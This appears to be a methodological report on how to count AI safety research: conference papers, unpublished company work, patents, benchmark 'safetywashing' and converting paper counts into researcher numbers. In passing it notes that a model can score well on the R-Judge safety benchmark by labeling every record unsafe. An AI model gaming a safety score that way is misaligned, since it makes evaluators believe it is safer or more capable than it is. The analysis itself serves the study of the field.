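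The most convincing examples are safety measures that themselves cause harm. Several papers found that toxicity filters or alignment training disadvantaged speakers of African American English. Although these are failures of safety methods, the papers present them as ethics issues.

The evidence about where papers appear is more mixed. The three ethics conferences published 55% of the race-focused papers but only 2.5% of all papers in the study. They published 63 safety papers, which is 3.7% of their total, compared with 3.1% at the other seven conferences. Silva and Oduro say that safety research barely enters the ethics conferences, but the count is low because those conferences are small.

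There are also good reasons to count safety and ethics separately. Someone who wants to know how much research deals with loss of control needs a figure that leaves out work on fair lending. A combined figure would also hide which field is growing. The combined share of papers rose from 5.1% in 2020 to 12.4% in 2025, but the ethics share rose only from 4.6% to 6.0%. The two fields also use different methods. About 10% of ethics papers use data from human participants, compared with about 1% of safety papers.

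Some people defend the distinction on grounds of severity. Silva and Oduro quote Geoffrey Hinton, who considers machines that outsmart and replace people a more serious threat to humanity than bias, and reply that what counts as catastrophic depends on who is judging. They also do not want safety researchers simply to absorb research on race on the safety field's existing terms.

Excluding racial harm from the definition of "safety" has real consequences for the people who suffer it if governments and companies use the word for the harms that deserve action first. If the word is only the name of a research topic, the exclusion does no more damage than excluding racial harm from cryptography. An analyst can avoid taking a side by publishing separate counts for safety, ethics and reliability, which readers can then combine.

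### What the choice of conferences leaves out

Both studies assigned each safety paper to one main subfield. The tracker's figures cover 2019 to 2026, and Silva and Oduro's cover 2020 to 2025.

| Subfield | Tracker | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 | 422 |
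| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems that are hard for people to check) | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
| Monitoring | 53 | 18 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 19 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems) | 27 | 37 |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 21 |
| Control (limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned) | 9 | 2 |
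| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 6 |
| Model organisms (models deliberately given a flaw for study) | 5 | 3 |
| Biorisk | 3 | 1 |
| AI welfare | 2 | 1 |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | not used | 91 |
| Auditing and third-party evaluation | not used | 13 |
| **Total** | **2,328** | **2,182** |

Several subjects central to worries about catastrophe barely appear in either study. Control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk together account for 101 papers (4.3%) in the tracker and 28 (1.3%) in the other study. More people may work on these subjects than the counts suggest, because neither study covers workshop papers, preprints, forum posts or company reports. Researchers who study biological weapons may also have good reasons not to publish the details.

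The small numbers partly result from assigning each paper only one main subfield. A paper that tests whether a chatbot could help someone make a pathogen might count as a dangerous-capability evaluation instead of biorisk, and a paper on control might count as monitoring. The boundaries between larger subfields can also shift considerably. Adversarial robustness and red-teaming are about the same size in the tracker, while in the other study red-teaming is more than three times as large. Together, they make up 25% of safety papers in both.

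A collection that doesn't start from conferences can be much larger. The LessWrong post *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database that began with about 350 safety papers, many of them found by Anthropic's Claude. Its creator, a former financial trader, then gathered around 8,000 papers that cite at least three of those, and Claude judged about 3,000 of the 8,000 to be clearly about safety. The database now holds close to 4,000 papers, compared with the 1,320 that the tracker found at its three conferences between 2020 and 2025.

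Claude used its own idea of safety, which may have been broader, so the gap doesn't measure how much the conferences miss. The method also favours papers that cite the same well-known work as the starting set, and it finds few papers that aren't on arXiv. It can't be used to calculate safety's share of AI research, because nobody knows how many papers a similar search would find across all of AI.

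## What work do publication counts miss?

Even a count that covered every journal, conference and preprint server would miss research that nobody submitted to them. Gaps like this lead to undercounts of safety research, but they don't always understate its share of AI research. If a company publishes its safety work but keeps most of its other research secret, safety will make up a larger share of its papers than of its research.

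### Research that companies don't publish

ETO cannot tell how much commercial and military research goes unpublished. Figures from Stanford HAI suggest that papers are a poor guide to what companies do. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models that the research group Epoch AI listed for 2025, but only 11.5% of the 2024 AI publications with a known affiliation. A company can build a model without having any new science to report, so the gap doesn't measure secrecy. But 80 of the 95 models were released without their training code, so companies clearly withhold a lot.

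In spring 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to the newspaper, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) mentions a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. DeepMind also reportedly held back work that showed Google's models doing worse than others or that described weaknesses in OpenAI's models (Sherwood News, *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*).

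The embargo alone would have a limited effect on yearly counts. A fixed six-month delay moves some of the first year's papers into the second, and after that each year gains about as many papers as it loses. Papers that never appear are a bigger problem. Safety researchers often study how models fail, so a company that holds back embarrassing results may hold back a larger share of its safety work than of its other work.

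For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. Google DeepMind's output fell steeply from 2023 to 2024, and they suggest that the company may be publishing less on purpose. But output also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which commercial secrecy can't explain. Some of the 2024 papers had probably not reached the database yet.

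Of the 9,439 papers, 1,178 were about safety and reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities. Only four papers in the database dealt with moderation and filtering, which companies use to block harmful requests and answers. Strauss and colleagues treat this subject as neglected. But somebody has to design and test the filters, so people at these companies may be doing the work without writing papers about it.

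An earlier count by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, used a narrower definition. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) included only technical research that could help prevent large-scale accidents or misuse. It counted 80 such papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about improving human feedback in training and 19 were about interpreting what happens inside a model. None was about controlling a model that might be misaligned.

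Delaney and colleagues give several reasons why a company might not publish its safety research. Some safety methods also make systems more capable, so a paper could help competitors or foreign governments. A paper on defences can show attackers how to get around them. Researchers may also not want to spend time writing papers. Delaney and colleagues see few problems with publishing interpretability research, but some work on resisting attacks is safer to keep secret. Published papers therefore probably overstate interpretability's share of companies' safety research.

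Counting papers was difficult even for only three companies. The first version of IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* counted 61 papers, but an error in the team's code had excluded other relevant ones. Correcting the error raised the total by 31%. Even after the correction, a reader who checked the area he knew called the data "fairly noisy" in a comment on Stein-Perlman's LessWrong post *IAPS* (2024).

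In *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke estimated how much of three companies' research was about safety. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's website, 86 posts from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's, and had a Gemini model judge from each title whether the work was about safety. The share rose at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic. A reader pointed out that Finke had not searched a separate website where Anthropic puts many of its safety posts, so the fall may not be real.

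Another reader made the more basic objection that the leading companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, so public data can't show what share of their work on those models concerns safety. If that is right, published papers overstate safety's share at these companies. But among Finke's own contacts, safety researchers at DeepMind seemed to report more trouble getting permission to publish. Both can be true if DeepMind restricts safety papers but restricts capability papers even more.

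### Reports, posts and company websites

Some research is public but hard to find in a database. OpenAlex, the catalogue behind Stanford HAI's totals, leaves out papers that companies publish only on their own websites. Strauss and colleagues found no papers from Anthropic in it. But OpenAlex includes most papers on arXiv, and some of Anthropic's best-known papers are on arXiv, so the records probably don't name Anthropic as the authors' employer. If so, a worldwide total would include those papers, but a total for Anthropic would not.

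To fill the gap, Strauss and colleagues added papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. Anthropic's count rose from zero to 62 papers, with credit for joint work split by author. They still missed one of OpenAI's most influential papers, on training a language model to follow instructions with human feedback. It had about 13,000 citations, compared with 17,709 in total for the OpenAI papers they found. Including it would have added one paper to OpenAI's count and raised its citations by almost three quarters.

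ETO uses other sources besides OpenAlex, but surprisingly, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among its top ten companies by number of safety articles from 2019 to 2024. Google has 363, Microsoft 326, IBM 241 and Robert Bosch, a German engineering company that makes car parts, 93. The tenth company has 76. ETO's broad definition of safety, which includes the reliability of any AI system, probably explains part of the ranking. But the AI Safety Research Tracker, which uses a narrower definition, found 74 safety papers with an OpenAI affiliation and 51 with an Anthropic one at just three conferences, though over a slightly longer period.

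Reports from research institutes and posts on forums such as LessWrong are even easier to miss. ETO's corpus covers journals, preprint servers and similar venues. Delaney and colleagues put their report on arXiv, where databases can pick it up, but counts will usually miss a report that exists only on an institute's website. They will also usually miss most system cards, in which companies describe the safety tests they ran on a new model. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards even though they were trying to capture what companies publish on their websites.

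Counting all this material would create new problems. A forum post may report months of experiments or may have been written in an afternoon. Finke thinks the biggest fault of the comparison between companies is that every item counts equally, because OpenAI seems to have a higher bar for a blog post than Anthropic does. To calculate safety's share, analysts would also have to add posts on other AI topics to the denominator.

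### Research in Chinese

ETO's corpus lacks many articles published only in journals based in China. Earlier versions had better coverage, but ETO and many other organisations outside China have lost access to the sources. ETO's classifiers and Stanford HAI's count are also limited to English text.

Missing sources may matter more than the classifier's language. In CSET's 2023 comparison, 19% of the papers that its English-only classifier selected also had a title or abstract in Chinese. Many papers from Chinese journals therefore include some English text, and an English-language classifier can sort them if they are in the database.

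The missing papers make China's safety count too low, but they may make safety's worldwide share too high. About 1.5% of the Chinese AI articles in ETO's current data are about safety, compared with about 3% worldwide. Suppose the corpus lacks 200,000 Chinese AI articles, and 1.5% of those are about safety. Including them would add about 3,000 safety articles, raising China's safety count by over 40% and the worldwide count by only about 5%. Safety's share of all AI research would fall slightly, from 3.0% to 2.9%. The 200,000 is invented, but adding any number of missing articles would lower the share, as long as safety is rarer in them than in the rest.

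### Missing details and recent years

A database may list a paper but lack the details analysts need. In ETO's corpus, 51% of articles have no abstract, 25% have no venue and 21% have no author. Without an abstract, a classifier relies mostly on the title, and many titles don't show whether a paper is about safety.

The 51% covers all 280 million articles, from every field and period, so it is a poor guide to recent AI papers. Strauss and colleagues had only 92 missing abstracts left after searching publishers' websites and other databases. Even if all 92 were among their 1,178 safety papers, that would be 8%. So missing abstracts are probably a minor problem for counts of recent AI research, at least when researchers look for them.

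Missing affiliations are a larger problem, and they are why 39.3% of the 2024 AI publications Stanford HAI counted have no known country. Authors may leave out their institution or write its name unusually, and sometimes a paper is credited to a group instead of named individuals. OpenAlex can sometimes infer an affiliation from an author's other recent papers, but not for someone who has published very little. Safety research has grown quickly and probably has many new authors, so it may have more missing affiliations than older fields.

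These gaps make national shares very uncertain, because the shares depend on what analysts assume about the missing records. The United States accounts for 7.3% of all AI publications from 2024, but 12.0% of those with a known country. The second figure is better only if papers without a country come from the same mix of countries as the others. If American authors had written all the papers without a country, which is unrealistic, the American share would be nearly 47%.

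Counts for recent years are also incomplete, and ETO warns that this applies to the last two years of its own data. ETO updates its corpus every week, but some of its sources update only every three months. A recent paper may also count as a preprint now and as a conference paper later, as records improve. Stanford HAI suggests that this may partly explain why conferences had a smaller share of AI publications in 2024 than in earlier years.

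Even a modest delay in indexing papers can hide growth. Suppose the number of papers grew by 20% last year, but the database holds 80% of last year's papers and 95% of those from the year before. Measured growth would be only about 1% (1.20 × 0.80 / 0.95 ≈ 1.01). Safety's share of AI papers changes much less, because the delay affects safety papers and other AI papers alike. If safety researchers post more of their work on arXiv than other AI researchers do, safety's share in the latest year may look slightly too high, because databases can index arXiv papers quickly.

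It is hard to tell how large the delay is in practice. Stanford HAI's total for 2023 barely changed between its 2025 and 2026 editions. Either few papers from 2023 arrived late, or Stanford HAI reused the earlier count.

### Safety papers that mainly make AI more capable

The gaps described so far make counts of safety papers too low, but counts can also be too high if they include papers that present general improvements in AI as safety research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied a related problem with benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. They define safetywashing as presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety. If scores on a safety benchmark rise with model size, a company can build a larger model and advertise it as safer.

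Ren and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, first gave each model a capability score. They took the results of 26 chatbots on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. If B is the table of rescaled results, with one row per model, and PC₁ is the list of weights, then

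capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one score captured about 71% of the variation in the results. Ren and colleagues then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the capability scores and the results on each safety benchmark. This correlation is 100% if the two rank the models in the same order and −100% if the orders are opposite. The table gives some of their results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

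| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions on long texts, used to study oversight | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognising what is morally acceptable | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Avoiding social stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resisting prompts written to bypass safeguards | Human jailbreaks | −31.4% |
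| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, the first four benchmarks measure much the same thing as an ordinary test of ability. Ren and colleagues concluded that this was true of around half the safety benchmarks they examined. They recommend that designers of safety benchmarks report each benchmark's correlation with capability, and that researchers concentrate on problems that making models larger won't solve on its own.

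A negative correlation between capability and safety scores is also hard to interpret, because a weak model can score well on safety by being unable to do much harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may be judged less safe than GPT-2 because it can help design weapons and GPT-2 can't.

Readers raised several objections under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's summary of the study. One was that newer models tend to be more capable and have also had more safety training, so a high correlation could show that safety research worked, not that the benchmark measures capability. The team agreed that correlation doesn't prove causation and may not hold for future models, but defended it as a starting point for deciding which problems will persist. Another reader noted that a benchmark can have a high correlation even if all models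 get nearly the same score. Such a benchmark is of little use for advertising, and a team member accepted that the paper should have explained this better.

Later work shows that these correlations can be unstable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined benchmarks for AI agents, including R-Judge, in which a model reads records of what agents did and decides which were unsafe. The link with capability depended on the scoring method. Across 20 models, the correlation with a general knowledge test was 0.71 for balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 for the share of safe records that a model correctly called safe. With only the first nine models, the second correlation had been 0.85.

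Wang and colleagues also found that a model can do well on R-Judge's official score, F1, by labeling everything unsafe. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so such a model would have a precision of 0.527, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models they tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A model may therefore get a high safety score without being safe or capable.

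None of this shows how many safety papers are mislabelled, because a good safety study can use a benchmark that tracks capability, for example to compare two training methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues do describe three ways mislabelling can happen: people may assume that anything from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher is safety research, companies may want to look responsible, and academics may want grants from funders who care about safety. These explanations are plausible, but the study doesn't measure how often any of them applies. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), an interview study of safety benchmark developers, offers a little support, as one participant questioned the incentives for creating these benchmarks.

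Ren and colleagues give one clear example of a misleading label. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions where the text doesn't give the answer, to see whether a model falls back on stereotypes. For comparison, it also includes versions where the text does give the answer. Scores on those versions had a 76.8% correlation with capability, yet Google DeepMind has reported them as a measure of safety.

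The classifiers behind most paper counts can easily mislabel papers because they rely on titles and abstracts, where authors choose how to present their work. Often there is also no correct label. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more useful, so companies would want it even if they didn't care about safety. Delaney and colleagues say there is no clear boundary between research on safety and research on usefulness, and 39% of the papers they counted were about improving human feedback.

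Alignment training and scalable oversight, two subfields whose benchmarks mostly track capability, account for 621 of the 2,328 safety papers in the AI Safety Research Tracker. Removing all 621 would lower safety's share of accepted papers from 4.2% to 3.1%. This rough adjustment surely excludes too many papers from these two subfields, since many of them deal with real safety problems. But it leaves interpretability, the largest subfield, unchanged, because Ren and colleagues did not test areas without well-established benchmarks.

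## What can patents show about safety work?

Companies that don't publish papers may still apply for patents, so a patent count could include safety work that a paper count misses. There seems to be no published count of patents on AI safety in the narrow sense, but there are a few for related subjects such as explainability and several for AI as a whole.

### Applications, grants and families

Suppose an inventor in Germany finds a new way to test image classifiers and applies for patents in the United States, Germany and Japan. The American office grants a patent first, the German office grants one a year later, and the Japanese office is still examining the application.

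| What the analyst counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Applications | 3 |
| Granted patents | 2 |
| Patent families | 1 |
| Families, by office of first grant | 1 for the United States |
| Families, by the inventor's home | 1 for Germany |

Counts of patent applications include ideas that a patent office will later reject. Counts of granted patents leave those out, but grants come later than applications. Counts of patent families, which group filings for the same invention, are the closest to a count of inventions.

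Stanford HAI counts patent families with at least one granted patent and assigns each to the country whose office published the first grant. In *Utility patents granted in artificial intelligence, machine learning, autonomy, and related advances* (2026), the US government's science statistics agency, NCSES, also counts granted families but assigns them by where the inventor lives. The 74.2% of AI patents that Stanford HAI attributes to China are therefore those first granted by the Chinese patent office. Most of their inventors probably live in China. The difference may matter more for the United States, where many foreign companies want patent protection.

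### How does a patent come to count as AI?

Patent offices give each application codes from international classification schemes, such as G06N3/02 for neural networks. These codes don't depend on the applicant's language or choice of words, but some AI inventions have codes only for the field that uses them, such as car-making or medicine.

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) therefore combined codes with keywords for its 2019 report on AI. Gojon, Migeon and colleagues (2018), in *Data collection method and clustering scheme*, describe the search, which covered about 59.3 million patent families. It selected a family that met any one of three conditions:

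- It had a code specific to AI.
- It contained a keyword specific to AI.
- It had a broader code and also contained a keyword related to AI.

The search produced 369,211 patent families. The team removed about 8% as irrelevant, mostly automation patents from before 1975, leaving 339,828. Stanford HAI and the OECD's *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* (2025) also combine codes with keywords. Stanford HAI first translates foreign titles and abstracts by machine.

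The US patent office uses machine learning instead. In *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update*, Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues (2025) classified 15.4 million American patents and published applications from 1976 to 2023. One invention can appear twice, first as an application and then as a patent.

Eight separately trained models each identify patent documents in one branch of AI, such as machine learning, computer vision, or planning and control. The training examples included clear AI patents from narrow searches, patents with no apparent connection to those, and borderline cases labelled by graduate students. Each model uses a document's abstract and its claims, which define what the patent protects, to estimate the probability that the document belongs to its branch. A document counts as AI if any of the eight probabilities is at least 50%.

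### The error rates of the American dataset

The new version of the dataset has a published precision of 68% and a recall of 79%, but these figures come from only 30 documents. Pairolero and colleagues compared the new version with the 2021 original by checking documents from 2019 that the two versions classified differently. The new version was right on 19 of the 30 and the original on 11. This is some evidence of improvement, but it is weak evidence of the error rate across all patents.

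In a better test, on 368 documents chosen at random from outside its training data, the original version had a precision of about 41% and a recall of about 38%. The team couldn't repeat this test on the new version because they had used those documents to train it.

People also find the task hard. Patent examiners who labelled a random sample had a precision of 35% and a recall of 82%. In another check, three reviewers each read 100 random documents that only the new version had labelled as AI. One agreed with the label for 59% of the documents and another for 20%. That gap is too large to be due to chance, so the reviewers must have had different ideas of what AI is. Pairolero and colleagues suggest that one reason is that many applications describe data passing through programmable logic, and it is hard to say when that becomes AI.

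As with papers, the total can be right even when many of the labels are wrong, as long as precision equals recall. At the 50% threshold, the new version selects about one and a half times as many documents as the original. Its total at that threshold is probably too high, because its recall was higher than its precision in most tests. Pairolero and colleagues suggest a threshold of about 86% for anyone who mainly wants an accurate total.

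They also compared the original dataset with CSET's, which uses codes and keywords. CSET found about 75,000 AI patents and applications worldwide for 2020. The American dataset, with its threshold set to balance precision and recall, had nearly 150,000 for the United States alone. Part of the gap exists because the patent office defines AI broadly and includes older technologies. Pairolero and colleagues also argue that searches like CSET's and WIPO's find mostly genuine AI patents but miss many others. *Data and methods for identifying artificial intelligence-related patents* finds serious weaknesses in widely used methods, including the patent office's own.

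### Why China has the most patents and America the most citations

Stanford HAI counted 3,866 AI patents granted worldwide in 2010 and 131,121 in 2024, a 34-fold increase. The United States accounted for 12.1% of the 2024 total, or about 15,900. (The text of the AI Index gives 15,290, but only the chart's figure of 15,920 fits the percentage.) The American share peaked at 42.8% in 2015 and has fallen since because China's total grew much faster. The American total for 2024 was still about four times the world total for 2010.

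American patents receive 52% of the citations that later patents make to AI patents, while Chinese patents receive 30%. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025) also found the United States ahead in citations for 2010 to 2023, although China had more patents.

Comparing the 52% with the 12.1% exaggerates the American advantage. The citation figure covers patents granted from 2010 to 2024, and the United States had a much larger share of patents in the earlier years. Older patents have also had more time to be cited. Following patents from each country for the same length of time is fairer, and American patents still do better on that measure, but by a smaller margin. Stanford HAI estimates that 19% of American AI patents still have no citation after ten years, compared with 44% of Chinese ones.

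Differences in patent law may explain some of what remains. Applicants in the United States must tell the patent office about any relevant earlier work they know of, so their lists of citations tend to be long. Patents in every country mostly cite others from the same country, so these long lists mainly raise the citation counts of American patents. Stanford HAI adds that researchers dispute how well citations measure a patent's importance. Legal standards for granting a patent also vary between countries, so the same research can lead to more patents in one country than in another.

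Subsidies can increase the number of patents without any increase in research. Chinese local governments long paid applicants for filing or obtaining patents, which made it worthwhile to patent inventions with little commercial value. In 2021 the national patent office told local governments to phase out the payments. Stanford HAI doesn't adjust its figures for subsidies, and the figures don't show how much of China's share is due to subsidies.

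One way to reduce this problem is to count only inventions that applicants try to protect in at least two countries. Filing abroad is expensive, so WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity* treats it as a sign that the applicant expects the invention to make money. The number of these international patent families in generative AI rose from 1,931 in 2023 to 3,297 in 2025. The total number of generative-AI families rose from about 14,000 to over 37,000 over the same period (WIPO, 2026), so the international share fell from about 14% to 9%. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *Global AI Patent Surge* (2026) notes that Chinese applicants usually file at home, and that many owners of recent patents haven't yet had time to file elsewhere. The measure therefore undercounts new inventions and those from companies that sell mainly in China.

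Delays in patent data are a particular problem for a field as young as AI safety. Offices typically publish an application about 18 months after it is filed, and a grant often takes longer. Most patents granted in 2024 therefore describe inventions from 2022 or earlier, but most of the growth in safety papers at leading conferences came after 2022. If safety patents have grown in a similar way, most of them are too recent to appear in the latest totals. PATSTAT, the database behind Stanford HAI's totals, also has coverage problems for some national offices, which Science-Metrix lists in *Patent and trademark indicators for the Science and Engineering Indicators 2026* (2026).

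### Counts of safety-related patents

The Emerging Technology Observatory's tables of AI safety research by country and company count only articles. WIPO's *PATENTSCOPE Artificial Intelligence Index* sorts AI patents into dozens of categories, such as cybersecurity, privacy and surveillance, but has none for AI safety. Its security categories mostly cover AI as a tool for catching fraud or intruders, which the Observatory's definition of safety excludes.

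The most direct count of a related subject is from PatSnap, a company that sells patent-search software. Its *Explainable AI Patent Landscape 2026* (2026) reports 5,644 patent families on explainable AI, with filings up 69% over three years after adjusting for delay. India receives the most filings, and universities are among the largest applicants. The count covers only one part of the broad definition of safety. It also can't be divided by Stanford HAI's total for 2024, because that total counts grants from a single year.

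*Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025), citing a Chinese research academy, says that as of April 2022, 63% of global AI patents were about privacy protection, 10% about interpretability and 6% about fairness. These are probably shares of patents on trustworthy AI, because shares of all AI patents would leave only 21% for everything else, including speech, vision and robotics. If so, they suggest that privacy, which is marginal to most definitions of safety, attracts far more patents than interpretability or fairness, but they don't show how many patents there are on any of the three.

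*A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI* (2023) includes 28 patents. One combines a model that people can interpret with one they can't, to explain the system's decisions. The review shows that patents on such subjects exist, but its selection of 28 isn't an estimate of the total.

### A hazard patent that isn't about AI safety

Someone who wants a better count might search for AI patents that mention danger. One result would be US patent 11436777, "Machine learning-based hazard visualization system", which Stanford HAI uses as an example of an AI patent. The system trains models to forecast when a hazard will reach a place, its path and its severity. Other models find infrastructure in aerial or satellite images, and the system then maps where the hazard and the infrastructure overlap.

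A search for "machine learning" and "hazard" would select this patent from its title alone. Filtering by codes for machine learning wouldn't remove it, because it is an AI patent. But the danger it addresses doesn't come from AI, so it isn't safety research under either the broad or the narrow definition. A person, or a language model with a careful prompt, would have to check whether the invention makes an AI system safer or uses AI to make something else safer.

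Papers have the same problem. CSET's *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* looked at how AI papers use words such as "safety", "security" and "reliability". Most used them in the sense policymakers have in mind, but a significant minority used them to describe how AI could improve the safety or reliability of some other system. The problem may well be worse in patents, since applicants usually describe a practical use for their invention, and preventing accidents is a common one.

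The search could also miss relevant patents. An application for a program that stops a chatbot from giving instructions for making weapons might describe it only as "filtering outputs according to a policy", which contains none of the search terms.

### Why might safety researchers not apply for patents?

Open publication may be one reason safety researchers patent less. They often want other developers to use their methods, and a patent would let its owner charge for them or refuse permission. Publishing a method before applying can also destroy the right to a patent in many countries. Plenty of evidence shows that safety researchers publish openly, but none of the counts shows that they patent less because of it. Some companies do both, filing a patent application shortly before the paper appears.

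Another possible reason is that many safety researchers work for non-profit organisations, which may see little point in paying for a patent they don't plan to sell or enforce. This is plausible for small research groups, but being outside industry doesn't stop universities and public institutes from patenting. WIPO's *Top Generative AI Patent Trends in 2025* lists the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhejiang University among the ten largest owners of generative-AI patents, and universities are prominent in PatSnap's count for explainable AI.

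Companies may also prefer secrecy, because they have to explain how an invention works when they apply for a patent. Strauss and colleagues note that companies increasingly keep research findings internal. This is evidence that companies keep some of their methods secret, but not that they do so more with safety methods than with other methods.

Some safety work may not qualify for a patent. The US patent office clarified in July 2024 that an AI invention needs a practical application, according to GreyB's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Patent Landscape*. A new chatbot filter could meet that requirement, but a theory of how agents form goals or a discovery about what happens inside a model probably couldn't, unless the researchers turned the discovery into a tool. It is unclear how much safety research the requirement affects.

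The clearest evidence is about OpenAI, which has few patents on any subject. GreyB's *OpenAI Patents* (2025) counts 37 patents in 16 families. Rapacke Law Group's *What Founders Must Know Before the Most Valuable AI Patents Lock Them Out* cites an estimate of roughly 69 families. Both are commercial sources, and neither figure includes applications that patent offices haven't published yet. Still, OpenAI's 74 safety papers in the AI Safety Research Tracker outnumber its patent families by either count. Alphabet, by comparison, has 1,083 patent families in generative AI alone. A low number of safety patents from OpenAI would therefore be better evidence of its general attitude to patents than of its interest in safety.

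### Could patents reveal work that papers miss?

The best argument for counting patents is that companies own most of them. According to *Owning the Intelligence*, multinational companies hold the majority of granted AI patents, whereas companies write only a small share of AI papers. To get a patent, a company must also describe its invention publicly, even if it would never let its staff write a paper about it.

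Patents may be useful for studying work on content filtering, because companies publish very little about it. If engineers at Google or Microsoft have invented better filters, patent applications may be the only public record of how those filters work.

But the companies with the most patents are often not the ones whose safety work is hardest to see. WIPO's list of the ten largest owners of generative-AI patents in 2025 includes SoftBank, Ping An Insurance and the State Grid Corporation of China, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and IBM are on the list, but they also have the most safety articles of any companies in the Observatory's data. Patents might show more of these three companies' work but add little about OpenAI's.

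A patent doesn't show that a company uses the invention or how much work went into it. A company may patent a safety method to stop competitors from using it, or file ten applications on small variations of one idea.

A useful first study could take all the AI patents of a few large companies and have a language model sort them by a written definition of safety, as the conference studies did with papers. People would then need to read a sample of both the selected and the rejected patents to estimate the model's error rates. Matching the inventors' names with the names on safety papers would show how much of the work had not already been counted.

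## Can the number of papers be turned into a number of people?

Converting a count of papers into a count of people requires the average number of authors per paper and the average number of safety papers per author.

people = papers × authors per paper ÷ safety papers per author

Multiplying papers by authors per paper gives the number of author slots, meaning all the names on all the papers. Dividing by papers per author allows for people who fill more than one slot. A second step turns people into full-time equivalents:

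FTE = people × share of working time spent on safety

ICLR and ICML accepted 999 safety papers in 2026. If these papers have six authors on average, they list 5,994 authors, counting repeats. If the average author appears on 1.3 of the papers, that is about 4,600 different people. If these people spend 30% of their working time on safety, they amount to about 1,400 full-time equivalents.

The six, the 1.3 and the 30% are all assumptions. The 30% time share is the least certain, and the result is proportional to it.

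| Share of working time spent on safety | FTE |
|---|---|
| 10% | 460 |
| 30% | 1,400 |
| 60% | 2,800 |

We have little evidence about how much of their time researchers spend on safety. Gavin Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, counted 94 people who had posted on the AI Alignment Forum since late 2018 and knew of 37 who worked full time on safety. If the other 57 spent a fifth of their time on it, the average across all 94 was about 50%. But people who post on an alignment forum are probably more committed than the typical author of a conference paper, and only about a sixth of the 2026 papers have a known link to a dedicated safety organisation.

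The estimate of 1,400 is fairly close to the 1,100 that 80,000 Hours cites from a count of organisations. The agreement doesn't confirm either figure, because a different guess about time would remove it. The two figures also cover different people. The formula leaves out anyone who had no safety paper accepted at these two conferences in 2026, including people whose papers were rejected (the conferences turn down at least 70% of submissions) and people whose jobs don't involve writing papers.

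### The authors of 6,442 papers

Real data can replace the assumptions about authors per paper and papers per author. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* lists who wrote the safety and ethics papers at 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025. Roytburg and Miller wanted to know how often the two groups work together, but their data also show how hard it is to decide who counts as a safety researcher.

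The researchers started with 102,329 papers and wrote two lists of keywords, 114 for safety and 102 for ethics, based on surveys of each field. The safety list includes "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", but also general words such as "testing" and "validation". The ethics list includes "gender bias", "facial recognition" and "copyright". Almost 12,000 papers matched at least one keyword. A Gemini model then judged whether each paper's main topic was safety or ethics, which left 6,442 papers with 20,690 authors.

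In a test, the keywords found 91% of 75 known safety papers and 80% of 75 known ethics papers. These figures are probably too high, because the known papers came from the same surveys as the keywords. The false positive rates were 41% for safety and 56% for ethics, which is why Roytburg and Miller added the language model. Two people then checked 120 of the model's decisions. One agreed with 109 of them and the other with 113. The two people agreed with each other on 111, or 92.5%. Roytburg and Miller report this as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, but it is the plain rate of agreement, and kappa would be lower.

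Each paper gets a score:

score = safety keywords matched ÷ all keywords matched

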